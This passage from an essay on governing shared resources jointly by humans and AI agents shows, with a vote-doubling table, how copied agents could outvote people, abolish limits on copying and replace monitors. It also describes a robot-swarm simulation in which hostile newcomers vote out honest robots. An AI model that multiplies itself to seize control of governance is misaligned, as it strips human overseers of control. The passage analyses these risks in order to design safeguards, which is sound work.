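Copying weakens most of these conditions. The group no longer has a firm boundary if every copy counts as a new member. The original members can still vote on the rules, but their votes count for less after each round of copying. Penalties also weaken, because an owner who loses one copy can make another, whereas a fisher banned from the water loses a livelihood. *Self-governing systems* (2025), which considers groups of people and AI, notes that a rule of automatic termination would not affect an AI as it would a person. Monitoring may last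 longer, but only until the copies have enough votes to replace the monitors.

### How copies win a vote

Suppose that 100 people and 100 agents govern a shared resource with one vote each. The agents then double repeatedly while the number of people stays the same:

| Doublings | People | Agents | Agents' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
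| 3 | 100 | 800 | 89% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,600 | 94% |

If the agents vote alike, as copies with the same instructions probably would, they have a majority after one doubling and 80 per cent of the votes after two. Requiring a larger majority helps only briefly. A two-thirds rule fails at the first doubling, a three-quarters rule at the second and a 90 per cent rule at the fourth. If the agents doubled every 30 days, as in the earlier budget example, even the 90 per cent rule would fail within four months. Owners could then use the agents' votes to abolish any limit on copying. A single owner who started with one of the 100 agents could outvote everyone else after eight doublings.

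In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 robots that jointly estimated how much of a floor was white and voted on which members to remove. A robot had to leave if at least half of the voters listed it as a suspect. Newcomers could not vote until they had contributed either one or ten valid estimates.

In one experiment, every newcomer was hostile, and two more arrived each time the swarm removed a robot. With the short wait before voting, the newcomers voted out honest robots and grew to 100 per cent of the swarm. With the long wait, they still reached 80 per cent, but most of them could not yet vote. The honest robots kept removing them, and the hostile share fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. Runs with eight real robots had broadly similar results.

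A waiting period therefore helps if the honest members can remove bad ones before they gain the vote. It would work less well against an attacker whose robots behaved perfectly until they could vote. The robots also could not change the waiting period. In a system that let members rewrite every rule, a hostile majority could abolish it.

### Votes for owners and fixed shares

The simplest remedy is to give votes to the people responsible for agents instead of to the agents. If the 100 people own all the agents, they have 100 votes in total, no matter how many copies they make. Ruan's rule that every agent must have a human owner would make this possible, as would a reliable register of agents. An owner could still gain votes by paying other people to be named as owners. Agents without owners would have no vote, even if the law let them trade.

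Without such a rule, some popular voting systems make copying more rewarding. Ruan proposes approving new institutions by quadratic voting, in which the cost rises with the square of the number of votes a member buys. One agent pays 10,000 credits for 100 votes, but 100 copies can buy one vote each for a total of 100 credits. Ruan relies on the citizen register to prevent this. Weighting votes by wealth avoids the problem, since copying an agent does not copy its money, but it gives control to the richest members.

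The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, suggests giving each person a representative agent that would learn their values and act for them. One agent per person would keep the votes equal. But the group admits that an agent could misunderstand its owner, especially on complicated questions such as climate law. If most people's agents ran on the same AI model, a single flaw could push thousands of votes the same way.

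Another remedy is to fix each group's share of the votes. People might always hold 60 per cent and agents 40 per cent. With 100 people and 400 agents, each person's vote would be worth six times an agent's. Copying agents could not increase their total share, though one owner could still make enough copies to dominate it. If all the agents voted together, they would need only 17 of the 100 people to vote with them to win.

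Requiring a majority in both groups would prevent that, but it would also let the agents' owners block any change. A safer rule would let agents vote on daily operations, such as a building's opening hours, but allow only people to change the constitution. *Self-governing systems* similarly argues that human values should come first as long as AI systems are not persons.

### Whether automated institutions push the public out

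Some critics object to automated oversight itself. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that algorithms already act as institutions, because they set the rules under which people deal with each other. The usual answer to the risks of AI agents is to add more algorithms that identify, license and monitor them. The critics think each new layer leaves less room for human decisions, until people no longer seem able to control software without more of it.

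Ruan's payment example gives some support to this worry. People write the charter and judge the dispute, but agents write the rule that stops the payment, and automated bodies check the amendment before the human board sees it. If the board saw only amendments that software had approved, it would face the danger that *Self-governing systems* describes, in which software chooses the options and people can only pick among them.

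Almeida and colleagues want people to set and record each agent's goals and to lead the audits. They prefer decisions to be made in many local centres where the public can take part. They cite an Australian programme that lets public servants develop and test AI tools in controlled settings. This is close to Ostrom's approach, though local bodies would struggle with agents that work in every country at once.

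The main reply is that people are too slow. The Collective Intelligence Project says that millions of agents will have to deliberate "without human bottlenecks". A rough calculation supports this concern. If agents made a million decisions a day and someone disputed one in every thousand, there would be 1,000 disputes a day. If each took a panel of three people three days, as in Ruan's example, about 9,000 people would have to sit on panels every day.

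Almeida and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with AI agents, and they would use automated systems alongside human institutions. The disagreement is therefore about which decisions to leave to software.

Stopping harm is usually more urgent than changing the rules, so software could halt a suspicious agent within seconds. The halt could expire after three days unless a person renewed it. Only people could ban the agent permanently or change the rule it broke. But with thousands of halts a day, reviewers might start renewing them without reading the evidence. The public body in charge would need enough staff to examine at least a random sample of halts properly, and the power to switch off an automated overseer that was often wrong.
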